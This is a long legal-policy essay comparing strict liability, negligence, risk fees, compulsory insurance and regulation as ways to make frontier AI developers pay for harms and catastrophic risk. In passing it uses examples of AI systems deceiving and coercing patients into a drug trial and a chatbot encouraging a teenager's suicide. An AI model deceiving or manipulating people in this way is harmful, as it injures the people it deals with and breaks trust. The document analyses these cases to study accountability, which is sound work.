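An economist would accept strict liability for AI alone if there were a reason connected with costs. Perhaps carelessness is harder to prove against a developer, or developers might release too many systems if they paid only for careless mistakes. Neither reason is special to AI, because drug makers and chemical plants raise the same problems. Shavell has argued that the law is mistaken to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities, and his reasoning would extend it to much besides AI.

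Corrective justice has more trouble justifying strict liability for the developer but not the radiologist. Each patient lost the same chance of treatment, and everyone involved took reasonable care. If the radiologist did not wrong the first patient, it is hard to see how the developer wronged the second. Civil recourse theory faces the same difficulty, unless its narrow exception for abnormally dangerous activities can be extended to an AI system that reads scans.

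Tilley's theory comes closest to an exception because the two-track system she defends separates people from their instruments, and so treats a human radiologist differently from a machine. But it would make the user of any machine that replaces human judgement strictly liable, including machines that contain no AI.

Henderson's theoretical argument is much weaker against Weil, whose proposal does not require a rule for treadmills. Weil wants to add some advanced AI systems to a category that already includes dynamite, for the same reasons that dynamite is included. Others would also sort AI harms by their features. Logue's test for enterprise liability depends on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it, and he would apply it to any product or service that causes physical harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different rules for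 different AI harms, and consider it a critical question whether tort law can manage such variety in what looks like a single subject.

### Misuse and benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers, mostly because of what strict liability would do to useful products. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. In another, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay in either case. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't foresee all the bad ones or easily insure against them.

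His broader objection is that strict liability makes a company bear all the costs of an activity when it collects only some of the benefits. For example, a developer might have to decide whether its model should answer questions about safe doses of a painkiller. Suppose the answers earn the company $1 million a year and are worth another $20 million to the people who ask, but a few people use them to harm themselves, at a cost of $5 million. The answers have a net benefit of $16 million, but under strict liability the company would lose $4 million by providing them, so it would make the model refuse. Under negligence, the company would not have to pay if a jury thought the answers were justified.

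Weil and Shavell would solve this with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision. If the government paid the company $50 million a year to develop AI, the company would receive the money whether or not its model discussed painkillers, and would still save $4 million by refusing to discuss them. Only a subsidy for answers about painkillers would help, and no official could calculate one for every question a model might receive.

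This is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against a rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which would not cover advice about painkillers or, after *Burkett*, most misuse. Ramakrishnan therefore also considers a rule limited to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. He asks how a court would classify a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. In his view, the three differ only in how much harm they are likely to cause, which a negligence court would consider anyway. A negligence court can also take into account that some dangerous capabilities are useful to defenders.

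He is right that the line would be one of degree, but courts have already drawn such a line between dynamite and garden fireworks. The benefit to defenders is a more serious problem, because a strictly liable developer would pay for every attack and earn nothing from those it helped prevent.

Weil's *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026) makes an opposing argument about activity. As Ramakrishnan reports it, the paper holds that negligence depends on whether the defendant took enough precautions, so negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a system whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. The usual comparison is with a driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. He puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court will find him negligent for choosing that route if he drives well.

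Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the system can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that said its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. The cases support him on the law, but a jury would then have to judge whether releasing the model was worth the risk when experts disagree about whether that risk was one in a million or one in a billion. Under strict liability, the patient would need to prove only that the system injured her and how badly.

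### What a bankrupt company would do

Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a company worth $5 billion whose system might do $200 billion of damage. Without precautions the chance of disaster is 2%, and the company can choose among three safety regimes. The table uses his figures and caps the company's loss at $5 billion.

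| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's expected payment | Total for company | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $400m |

The comprehensive regime is clearly best for society, but a strictly liable company that cared only about money would choose the basic one. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays no damages. If the court treats the advanced regime as reasonable care, adopting it costs the company $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic one, so it spends the extra money.

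Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes, but on his own figures the incentive is big enough only for the advanced one. If the court insisted on the comprehensive regime, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, so it would choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. Negligence still gives a better result than strict liability here, but only if the court requires less than the public needs. Compulsory insurance could change this calculation under either rule, as long as insurers charged less for safer systems.

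### Who pays for the insurance

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many scholars favour it for commercial AI because carelessness is so hard to prove when a system is opaque. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. If the developer's liability insurer covers the same injuries, the developer passes on the cost through higher prices, and the public pays for two sets of cover.

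Suppose an AI that reads medical scans causes $50 of injury per scan on average, and health insurance already covers most of it. Strict liability adds at least $50 to the price of each scan. If it makes the developer only careful enough to prevent $20 of injury per scan, patients may be worse off. The loss shrinks if health insurers can recover their payouts from the developer and lower their premiums, although recovering them adds legal costs.

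The argument works best when the possible victims are also the customers, because a stranger injured by somebody else's AI system does not pay for the developer's insurance, at least not directly. The argument also matters less for catastrophes, because no health insurer could pay for a million deaths at once, so there would be little cover to duplicate.

Product liability, which is partly strict, raises a related worry that it could discourage safety measures. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) considers a rule that makes a developer liable whenever a guardrail does not do what the developer intended. He calls the effect a "perfection tax" because each imperfect safeguard a company adds gives plaintiffs a new failure to sue over. He would instead ask whether the system was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That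 test seems sensible for users, but less so for bystanders, who have not read the warning.

### Theory or incentives

Weil and Ramakrishnan would still disagree about strict liability even if they agreed on a complete theory of tort law. They differ over whether developers would withhold useful tools, whether juries can judge a decision to release a model, and what a company does when it faces bankruptcy. These are mostly questions about how companies and courts behave, and evidence could in principle answer them.

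If they instead agreed about behaviour, and strict liability turned out to make AI safer without keeping anything useful off the market, Weil would have won most or all of the argument with Ramakrishnan. Sie would still object that a careful developer has not wronged the patient, and Henderson would still object that the law was treating like cases differently. Theory therefore still matters, but mainly as an objection to a rule that covers every AI system and no other product. It is a much weaker objection to imposing strict liability on a few very dangerous systems, as the law already does for dynamite.

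Theory also affects the details of the negligence rule. When a model behaves outrageously, for instance by encouraging a teenager to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness without further proof. One objection is that making plaintiffs search a company's files uncovers useful facts. He replies that it is arguably wrong to put a family with a good claim through that for everyone else's benefit. His rule would also help the coerced patients in the drug trial, since the system plainly should never have deceived people into medical treatment. They would have a good chance of recovering their ordinary losses even if no court called AI abnormally dangerous.

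If the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken every reasonable precaution, a corrective justice theorist might doubt that it had to compensate the patients even for those losses, let alone pay Weil's larger charge.

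## Charging for catastrophic risk by statute, fine or fee

A legislature could make developers pay for catastrophic risk without labelling any of the payment as damages. Weil warns that his argument for liability is not an argument that judges should create it.

The corrective justice objection still applies to some statutes. Suppose Congress told juries to add $20 million to the damages of every patient whom an AI system coerced into a drug trial. The statute would ease worries about fair notice and about the rule spreading to other industries, but the company would still be paying the patient for a danger to other people. Coleman's premise, that the state may take one person's money and give it to another only within the limits of justice, applies to legislators as much as to judges. The theorists would have much less to object to if the statute took the charge out of the patient's lawsuit,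 because then nobody would be claiming that the company owes her the money.

### How workers' compensation replaced a tort

Workers' compensation is an example of charging for harm by statute instead of through tort suits. In the nineteenth century, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine had to sue his employer for negligence, and he often lost because a fellow worker had caused the accident or because he had known the job was dangerous. Under the statutes that states began passing around 1910, the employer pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker gives up his negligence suit, including any claim for pain and suffering.

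New York's highest court struck down one of the first of these laws in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911). It held that making a blameless employer pay took his property without due process of law. A corrective justice theorist would say something similar if the payments were damages for a wrong. New York amended its constitution and passed a new statute, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1917, noting that both sides had given something up. The legislature treated injuries as a cost of running a factory and decided that the owner should pay it. One can think this arrangement fair without believing that the owner wronged anybody.

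A civil recourse theorist could regret that the worker loses the power to sue, as with Sie's no-fault fund, but that loss does not make the replacement a distorted tort.

Workers' compensation is only a partial precedent for Weil, because it pays people who have actually been injured. Ramakrishnan notes that Jin Yoshikawa proposed universal no-fault insurance for AI injuries in 2019, and this is probably the closest equivalent for AI. It would pay the patients' bills but charge nothing for the danger to everyone else. The premiums are a more useful precedent, because insurers charge many employers more if their workers have had a lot of accidents. That gives an employer a financial reason to prevent accidents even though no court will blame him for one.

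### Four ways to charge $2 billion

In Weil's Lawfare example, an AI system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Suppose the developer is worth $50 billion. A legislature could try to charge the developer for this risk in any of four ways.

| Method | Who pays whom | When | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | The developer pays the injured plaintiffs | After a smaller accident and a verdict | The injury, its cause and the size of the wider risk |
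| Civil penalty | The developer pays the state | After a breach of a rule, whether or not anyone is hurt | The breach |
| Risk-based fee or tax | The developer pays the state | Before training or release | Only an estimate of the risk |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays an insurer, which pays victims | Premium before release, compensation after an accident | The insurer's estimate for the premium, a valid tort claim for the compensation |

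The bills would be very different. If one release in ten leads to a suit, punitive damages have to total $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. If inspectors catch half of the developers who break a rule, the penalty has to be $4 billion. Every developer pays the fee, so it can be $2 billion. An insurer has no reason to charge for losses above the policy's limit, so the premium on a $10 billion policy, about the largest Weil thinks insurers now sell, would include only $20 million for the catastrophe (0.2% of $10 billion), plus the insurer's costs and profit.

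A civil penalty also does not reach a developer that follows every rule and still releases a system with a 0.2% chance of disaster. Penalties are better suited to making companies do particular things. For example, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress under which developers could face penalties for failing to meet key obligations, including reporting and outside audits.

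Corrective justice and civil recourse theorists have not compared these four methods, so we have to infer their objections. A fine avoids most of their objections to punitive damages because the state, though it needs a reason to take the developer's money, does not claim to be the victim. Colby might object to imposing a fine without a criminal trial, because he thinks a penalty meant to stop some conduct altogether may call for one.

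A fee gives them even less to object to. Coleman accepted that charging by probability may be fine for taxes, licence fees and prices. Aristotle would presumably have put such a fee under distributive justice, because it divides a burden among many people according to the danger each of them creates. A developer could still complain that it was paying too much compared with a more dangerous rival, but that complaint would be about fair shares and need not involve any patient. The coerced patients would recover their $100,000 each by suing in the ordinary way, and none of them could give up the public's $2 billion in a settlement.

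Compulsory insurance is also easy to accept if it covers only ordinary compensation. Requiring it to cover Weil's punitive awards too would bring back the objection to those awards, and some states forbid companies to insure against punitive damages.

The fee has another advantage over punitive damages when the charge for the risk exceeds the company's worth. A developer worth $50 billion might reasonably risk the $81 billion award considered earlier, but it could not train the system if it had to pay that amount first. An accurate estimate of the risk therefore matters more with a fee, because a figure ten times too high would stop a useful system from being trained.

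### Trout's government insurance scheme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a fee of this kind in detail. The government would act as insurer of last resort, much as the US government already backs private insurers for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Any developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large for private insurers.

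An agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. It would also survey experts, perhaps every year, on how likely each one is, including the developers, who know the most but have an obvious reason to lie.

To get honest answers, Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, published by the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted score higher. Suppose the question is whether the chance of some disaster is above one in 1,000. The experts predict on average that 25% will answer yes, but 40% do. A yes then scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, about 0.47, while a no scores the natural logarithm of 60/75, about −0.22.

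The method works because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that belief to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects to do best by answering truthfully. This holds only if she expects most of the others to be honest.

A developer might still give up the reward to get a lower fee. Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's own answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. Ignoring its own answers could, however, lead a developer to exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout also suggests using mostly independent experts, fining developers heavily for colluding, and rewarding whistleblowers.

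The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no public money, while a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers receives another $12 million in public money, for a total of $16 million. The formula thus directs public money to research that several developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others.

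The plan has some weaknesses. The truth serum rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. He criticises the indemnity fees that American nuclear plants paid, which were a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by planning a smaller plant. But he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question is about disasters from a model trained with a given amount of it. Two developers who used the same amount might then pay the same fee, even if one was far more careful. He does mention individual fees, so the survey could cover each developer separately, as it would have to for the fee to reward care.

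For the largest risks, the scheme is insurance only in name because, as Trout notes, neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe. He also describes the fee as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others, and that description fits extinction risk better. If the government survived a disaster, victims could collect compensation from it. A corrective justice theorist ought to welcome that, even though the developer would not be the one paying.

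### Surveys against juries

Trout has four objections to Weil's plan. First, it would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way that might violate the Constitution and would change doctrine throughout tort law. Second, small accidents that signal a larger danger may be hard to find. Third, courts would improvise their estimates of how those accidents relate to the larger danger, and the estimates would vary greatly from case to case and leave out much of what people know. Fourth, a developer would receive a very indirect signal about what to fix, and might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

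Weil answers the third objection in his reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who want to rely mainly on regulation. He argues that anyone who tries to reduce AI risk, whether a regulator, a philanthropist or a government handing out subsidies, has to assume something about the size of the risk to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. He thinks a jury is better placed than most of them to do this, because it sits after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

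He also prefers liability to a tax on AI risk because he expects that people will often be able to trace an injury to a particular AI system, while nobody can easily measure how much danger a particular decision by a developer adds. Governments can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because each ton adds about as much to climate change whoever emits it, and they can't rely on liability instead because nobody can trace a flood to one power station.

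This is a good reply on the estimates, since Trout's survey also depends on them, but it does not address the weak signal. A developer under Trout's scheme would know before training a model what it had to pay and which dangers the survey covered, whereas under Weil's it would have to guess whether anyone would sue and which expert the jury would believe. The jury would also have its extra information only about systems that had already hurt someone.

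A legislature could use both kinds of evidence by basing the fee on a survey and raising it for a developer whose system had a near miss, much as insurers raise an employer's premium after a run of accidents. The near miss would then affect what the developer paid, as Weil wants, without giving any patient a windfall.

### What a private insurer would add

Trout has a separate plan for catastrophes that are very large but still insurable. His companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), models the plan on nuclear power. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American law has capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and required plants to carry insurance. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance, and victims could not sue anyone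 else.

Weil rejects the nuclear model. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate people, but not if it is meant to prevent disasters that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Trout replies, in effect, that bankruptcy already caps what a company can lose, so a cap well above the company's worth, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would give it more to lose. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them do less. Insurance for $200 billion would be hard to find, since that is twenty times the largest policy Weil thinks insurers now offer. Trout expects insurers to pool their money to provide it.

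A civil recourse theorist would have a good reason to object to the rule that victims can sue only the developer. If a hospital ignored clear warnings about the system that coerced its patients, and the accident fell under the scheme, the patients could not sue the hospital. The rule keeps insurance cheaper by reducing litigation, but the patients would lose a claim against someone who wronged them.

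Compulsory insurance can also give a company less reason to be careful, because somebody else will pay for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this problem, known as moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, insist on safety measures, raise its premium or refuse to cover it. He thinks they are most useful for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company whose product injures its own customers will lose business anyway. Managers often stay in their jobs for only a few years, and a premium turns a distant danger into a cost they have to meet now.

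Trout recommends an insurance requirement for AI that covers only catastrophic risks and only a few major developers. He would forbid them to meet it through an insurer they own outright, and would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own together. The nuclear industry has a mutual, whose members must also join a body that inspects plants. According to his companion paper, when a utility once ignored warnings, that body took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and got the chief executive and chief operating officer fired.

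Trout now works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. In earlier papers, he worried that developers could not pay for the harm they caused. He now sees little evidence of this for the major developers and thinks that competition and overconfidence matter more. He may be right about a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay the $10 trillion owed for a million deaths at $10 million each.

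He also points out that European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive foreseeable losses over a year with 99.5% confidence, which means failing no more than once in 200 years. This makes insurers consider rare events, but taken by itself, a catastrophe with a 0.2% (one in 500) chance of happening in a given year would not require them to hold any capital.

### Statutes and bills so far

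The laws that legislators have passed or proposed are much less ambitious than any of these plans. Ramakrishnan lists two California statutes from 2025. AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, and SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. AB 316 should be compatible with every theory of tort law discussed here, because it removes a defense and the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant committed a tort against her.

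He also lists bills in two other states. A Michigan bill would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue for damages, including punitive damages. A Florida bill would let minors and their guardians sue for up to $10,000 per violation. A fixed maximum gives companies clear notice of what they could owe for each violation, as did the railway penalties that the Supreme Court upheld in 1919.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still describes as a proposal. It would treat AI systems as products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. A business that uses a system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it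 without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent.

Courts could reach part of this result without Congress. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. But the parties agreed to settle, so no higher court had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Congress could decide the question for every state by passing a statute.

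The AI LEAD Act would also let state attorneys general sue. Zipursky thought that tort law would disappear if attorneys general took over all negligence suits, but under this bill victims would keep their own claims. A corrective justice theorist might ask who receives the money when the state wins, and would have little reason to object if it went to the people the AI system had injured.

Legislators produced several more proposals in 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft that would require developers and businesses using AI to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that a bill put forward in October by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally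 liable for hacking. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

None of these proposals appears to charge anyone for a disaster that did not happen. They mostly concern who can sue whom over an injury, so they raise few of the objections that Weil's plan does. In October 2026, Weil was still calling for changes that would make companies answer for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

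The Trump administration also favours liability, but mainly under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, partly because few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be or how to divide responsibility between developer and user.

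## Whether the objection favours regulation over liability

Someone who accepts the distortion claim might want regulators rather than courts to prevent catastrophes, which is the opposite of the Trump administration's policy. No corrective justice or civil recourse theorist appears to have made this argument about AI, so we have to reconstruct it.

1. Tort law exists to right wrongs between particular people.
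2. A company whose system injures a few people and endangers everyone else has wronged only the people it injured.
3. Courts should use tort law only for the purpose it exists to serve.
4. The danger to everyone else is serious enough that the state should do something about it.
5. If courts don't deal with that danger, regulators must.

Therefore regulators should deal with it instead of courts.

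Pluralists such as Calabresi deny that righting wrongs is tort law's only purpose. The claim about who has been wronged is true of negligence law today, though a legislature could make endangerment a wrong. The claim that courts should stick to tort law's original purpose needs a further premise, such as Coleman's about justice and state force, because institutions often come to serve purposes they weren't designed for.

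Almost everyone would agree that the state should do something about the danger, but that premise comes from neither theory. Weinrib's account of what a motorist owes a cyclist does not determine how much a government should spend on safety. The last premise is false as it stands, because a legislature could also charge developers a fee or require them to buy insurance.

Even if all five premises are true, the argument could show at most that the state should regulate instead of adopting Weil's extra charge, not instead of allowing lawsuits. The argument is only against that charge, which would make the company pay an injured patient for the danger to other people. It gives no reason to stop her suing over her own injuries, which both theories treat as a central use of tort law. Those suits also make developers more careful, and Coleman and Weinrib have no objection to that.

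### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell made a much better argument for regulation in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (*Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984). He asked whether liability or regulation does more to keep down the combined cost of accidents, precautions and administration, and thought the answer depended on four things.

One consideration is that whoever best understands a risk and the cost of reducing it should decide on the precautions. Usually that is the party creating the risk. A regulator who has to write one rule for a whole industry will be too strict with some companies and too lax with others. But sometimes an agency knows more, because understanding the danger takes research that no single company has a reason to pay for.

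The choice between regulation and liability also depends on whether the injurer could pay for the harm. A regulator can order a precaution before anyone gets hurt, so the company's wealth matters much less than it does in a lawsuit. In Ramakrishnan's bankruptcy example, a regulator could require the $200 million safety regime that neither liability rule gave the company enough reason to adopt.

Shavell also considered the chance that nobody would sue. Victims may not know what hurt them, or their losses may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

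The remaining factor is administrative cost. Courts spend money only after somebody has been hurt, whereas inspectors spend it on safe and dangerous businesses alike. If 10,000 garages cause 20 serious accidents a year, and each lawsuit costs $100,000, the lawsuits cost $2 million. Inspecting every garage at $1,000 a visit would cost $10 million.

For most everyday activities, knowledge and administrative cost favour liability, while the injurer's limited wealth and chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Frontier AI is unusual because administrative cost also favours regulation, or at least is only a weak argument against it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An agency that spent $100 million a year on each would cost $500 million a year, compared with an expected harm of $2 billion from a single system in Weil's Lawfare example.

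None of these factors concerns wrongs, rights or repair, so someone could accept Shavell's case for regulation without any view about what tort law is for. His case would be much weaker if developers were rich enough to pay for almost any disaster and victims could always trace their injuries, but those changes would not affect the corrective justice objection to paying one patient for everyone's danger.

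Shavell wanted regulation to work alongside lawsuits rather than replace them, and he thought that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. If it did, no company would do more than the rules required, even if it was unusually dangerous or could easily take a precaution the regulator had not thought of.

### The exchange in Lawfare

Van der Merwe and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI and give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but they see advantages in having both. A court can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. A company that wants to weaken the law has to influence courts in many states instead of one agency. Because courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, the threat of a lawsuit also gives developers another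 reason to obey those rules. This helps most where inspectors would struggle to notice a breach.

They add limits that are not on Shavell's list. Judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair. The law also develops slowly, because cases take years and most settle before a judge can set a precedent.

Liability can also fail to deter an overconfident developer. Suppose three developers build equally dangerous systems. Each would earn $4 billion by releasing its system, and the expected harm from each is $5 billion, so none of them should. The developers estimate the harm at $3 billion, $5 billion and $7 billion. Their estimates are right on average, and all three expect to pay for whatever harm they cause. But the developer with the lowest estimate will release its system, because liability leaves each developer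 to decide using its own estimate. A rule that binds all three would apply regardless of their estimates.

In his reply, Weil makes liability the main policy and uses others to fill its gaps. His main reason is that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it. Some safety rules would be so clearly worthwhile that a developer facing liability would follow them without being required to. For the rest, a regulator has to estimate how big the risk is, how much the rule would reduce it and how much it would hold back useful work, and Weil expects even a capable regulator to get some of these estimates wrong.

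He also thinks regulation is good at spreading precautions that people already understand but bad at encouraging companies to invent better ones. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no set of rules short of a ban on building them would ensure safety. A strictly liable developer would have a reason to look for new precautions because finding them would save it money. A developer liable only for negligence would have less reason to look, since reasonable care normally means using the precautions that already exist.

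This argument is strong against a regulator that prescribes technical safety measures, but weaker against one that can refuse permission, because an official who does not know how to make a system safe may still be able to see that the developer doesn't know either. Weil could fairly reply that an official who demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every very capable system, which would amount to a ban. But then the disagreement is about how much risk to accept while nobody knows how to make these systems safe, and developers' superior knowledge doesn't settle that.

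The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Weil accepts that liability does little to stop companies from moving to countries with weaker laws, or to coordinate the United States with China. He would like a treaty under which each country enforced the other's tort judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. He thinks developers may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers, which may call for security rules and direct government help. He also accepts that releasing a model openly may need separate regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits even with a robust regulator.

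The two sides disagree about what developers, juries and officials know and how companies respond to incentives. Neither appeals to corrective justice, and someone who thinks tort law exists only to right wrongs could take either side.

### What a developer would rather not know

Weil's argument depends on developers using what they know, but liability can give them a reason not to learn more. Ramakrishnan's 2026 case for regulation centres on this problem.

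Suppose a system already in use has injured 1,000 people, at a cost of $100,000 each, and only 50 of them would ever trace their injuries to it. If the developer does nothing, it expects to pay $5 million. If it investigates, identifies every victim and publishes the results, it could owe $100 million. The investigation might show how to prevent the next thousand injuries, but the developer would expect to pay for only 50 of those. Preventing them would therefore save it only $5 million, so it is financially better off not investigating.

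Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability and negligence each make this problem worse in a different way. Under negligence, a company's research into a danger can help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it and did too little. Under strict liability, she does not need to prove that. Evidence that the system caused the injury is nearly all she needs, so the company has more to lose by discovering that evidence.

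Weil's plan would make the problem worse, because a developer's own estimate of the danger could determine how much it paid. If the company wrote an internal memo with a tenfold higher estimate of the chance of extinction, the award could be almost ten times larger, so a cautious lawyer would advise against writing the memo.

Companies in every industry have some reason to avoid learning about the risks they create. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive matters more in AI because AI companies have so much of the expertise and because nobody yet understands the worst risks well. He considers it plausible that learning more about those risks is the most urgent task in governing frontier AI. If so, a legal system that discourages the best-informed people from investigating does serious harm.

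Lawsuits also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private suits have played a direct part in starting car recalls. The complaints against OpenAI over suicides and killings include the allegation that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Without the suits, the public might have heard much less about this. So although the threat of a suit discourages a company from creating records, an actual suit exposes the records it has. Which effect is larger for AI is an empirical question that a few complaints from 2025 cannot settle.

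Liability can also make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer worth $50 billion might consider a project with a 10% chance of earning $100 billion and a 90% chance of losing everything it has. It would normally refuse, since it would lose $35 billion on average. But if its system has already caused a disaster and it expects to owe the victims $60 billion, refusing would leave its owners with nothing, while accepting would give them a 10% chance of being left with $90 billion. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in this position might race even faster to build more powerful AI.

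He considers several ways in which a legislature could repair these incentives:

- extra damages when a developer loses a suit over a harm that it had not discovered and disclosed, or had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose
- extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent investigators
- personal liability for its officers and directors if it caused a catastrophe without having hired such investigators
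- penalties, extra damages or personal liability if a comparable developer was already using a precaution that might have prevented the catastrophe

The extra damages might have to be very large. In the example of the 1,000 injuries, hiding the harm would cost the company as much as disclosing it only if each of the 50 successful plaintiffs collected $2 million, twenty times her loss. This again follows Polinsky and Shavell's rule, and judges might well apply the limits on punitive damages to such awards. A corrective justice theorist would also ask why 50 people should collect what the company owes to 950 others. Ramakrishnan would allow a legislature to send the extra money to the government, which avoids overpaying the 50 even if the limits on punitive damages still apply.

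He doubts that any such change would be enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent private firms or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone gets hurt. This is a change of emphasis from his September 2024 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, which suggested that detailed safety regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging.

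Developers still have a motive to hide dangerous capabilities under regulation, because reporting one may force them to delay a profitable release. A rule that only requires companies to report what they find has much the same weakness as liability. The systems must therefore be tested directly by people who can risk annoying the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of frontier laboratories founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, that some of these founders probably still hold shares, and that the organisations depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access. He was explaining why plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, but a regulator that relied on private auditors would face the same difficulty.

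### What victims would lose

If victims are owed redress, the theories behind the distortion claim also limit what regulation may replace. John Goldberg defended a version of this idea in "The Constitutional Status of Tort Law" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2005), arguing that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process includes a right to a body of law for the redress of private wrongs. He traced the idea to Locke and Blackstone. The right does not protect any particular rule, so legislatures can still amend tort law, but they would need a good reason to leave victims without any redress.

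On this view, even an excellent system of AI inspections would not make up for a ban on lawsuits. Inspections make it less likely that an AI system will injure someone, but a person who was injured anyway would have no one to hold to account.

The US Supreme Court has never gone as far as Goldberg. When it upheld New York's workers' compensation law in 1917, it doubted whether a state could abolish workers' rights to sue without putting something adequate in their place. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), it upheld a $560 million cap on liability for a nuclear accident. It said the Constitution did not clearly require any substitute for the lost claims, but it thought the law provided a reasonable one, partly because Congress had promised to take further action if damage exceeded the cap. An American cap on AI liability would probably survive a similar challenge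 if it came with guaranteed payments.

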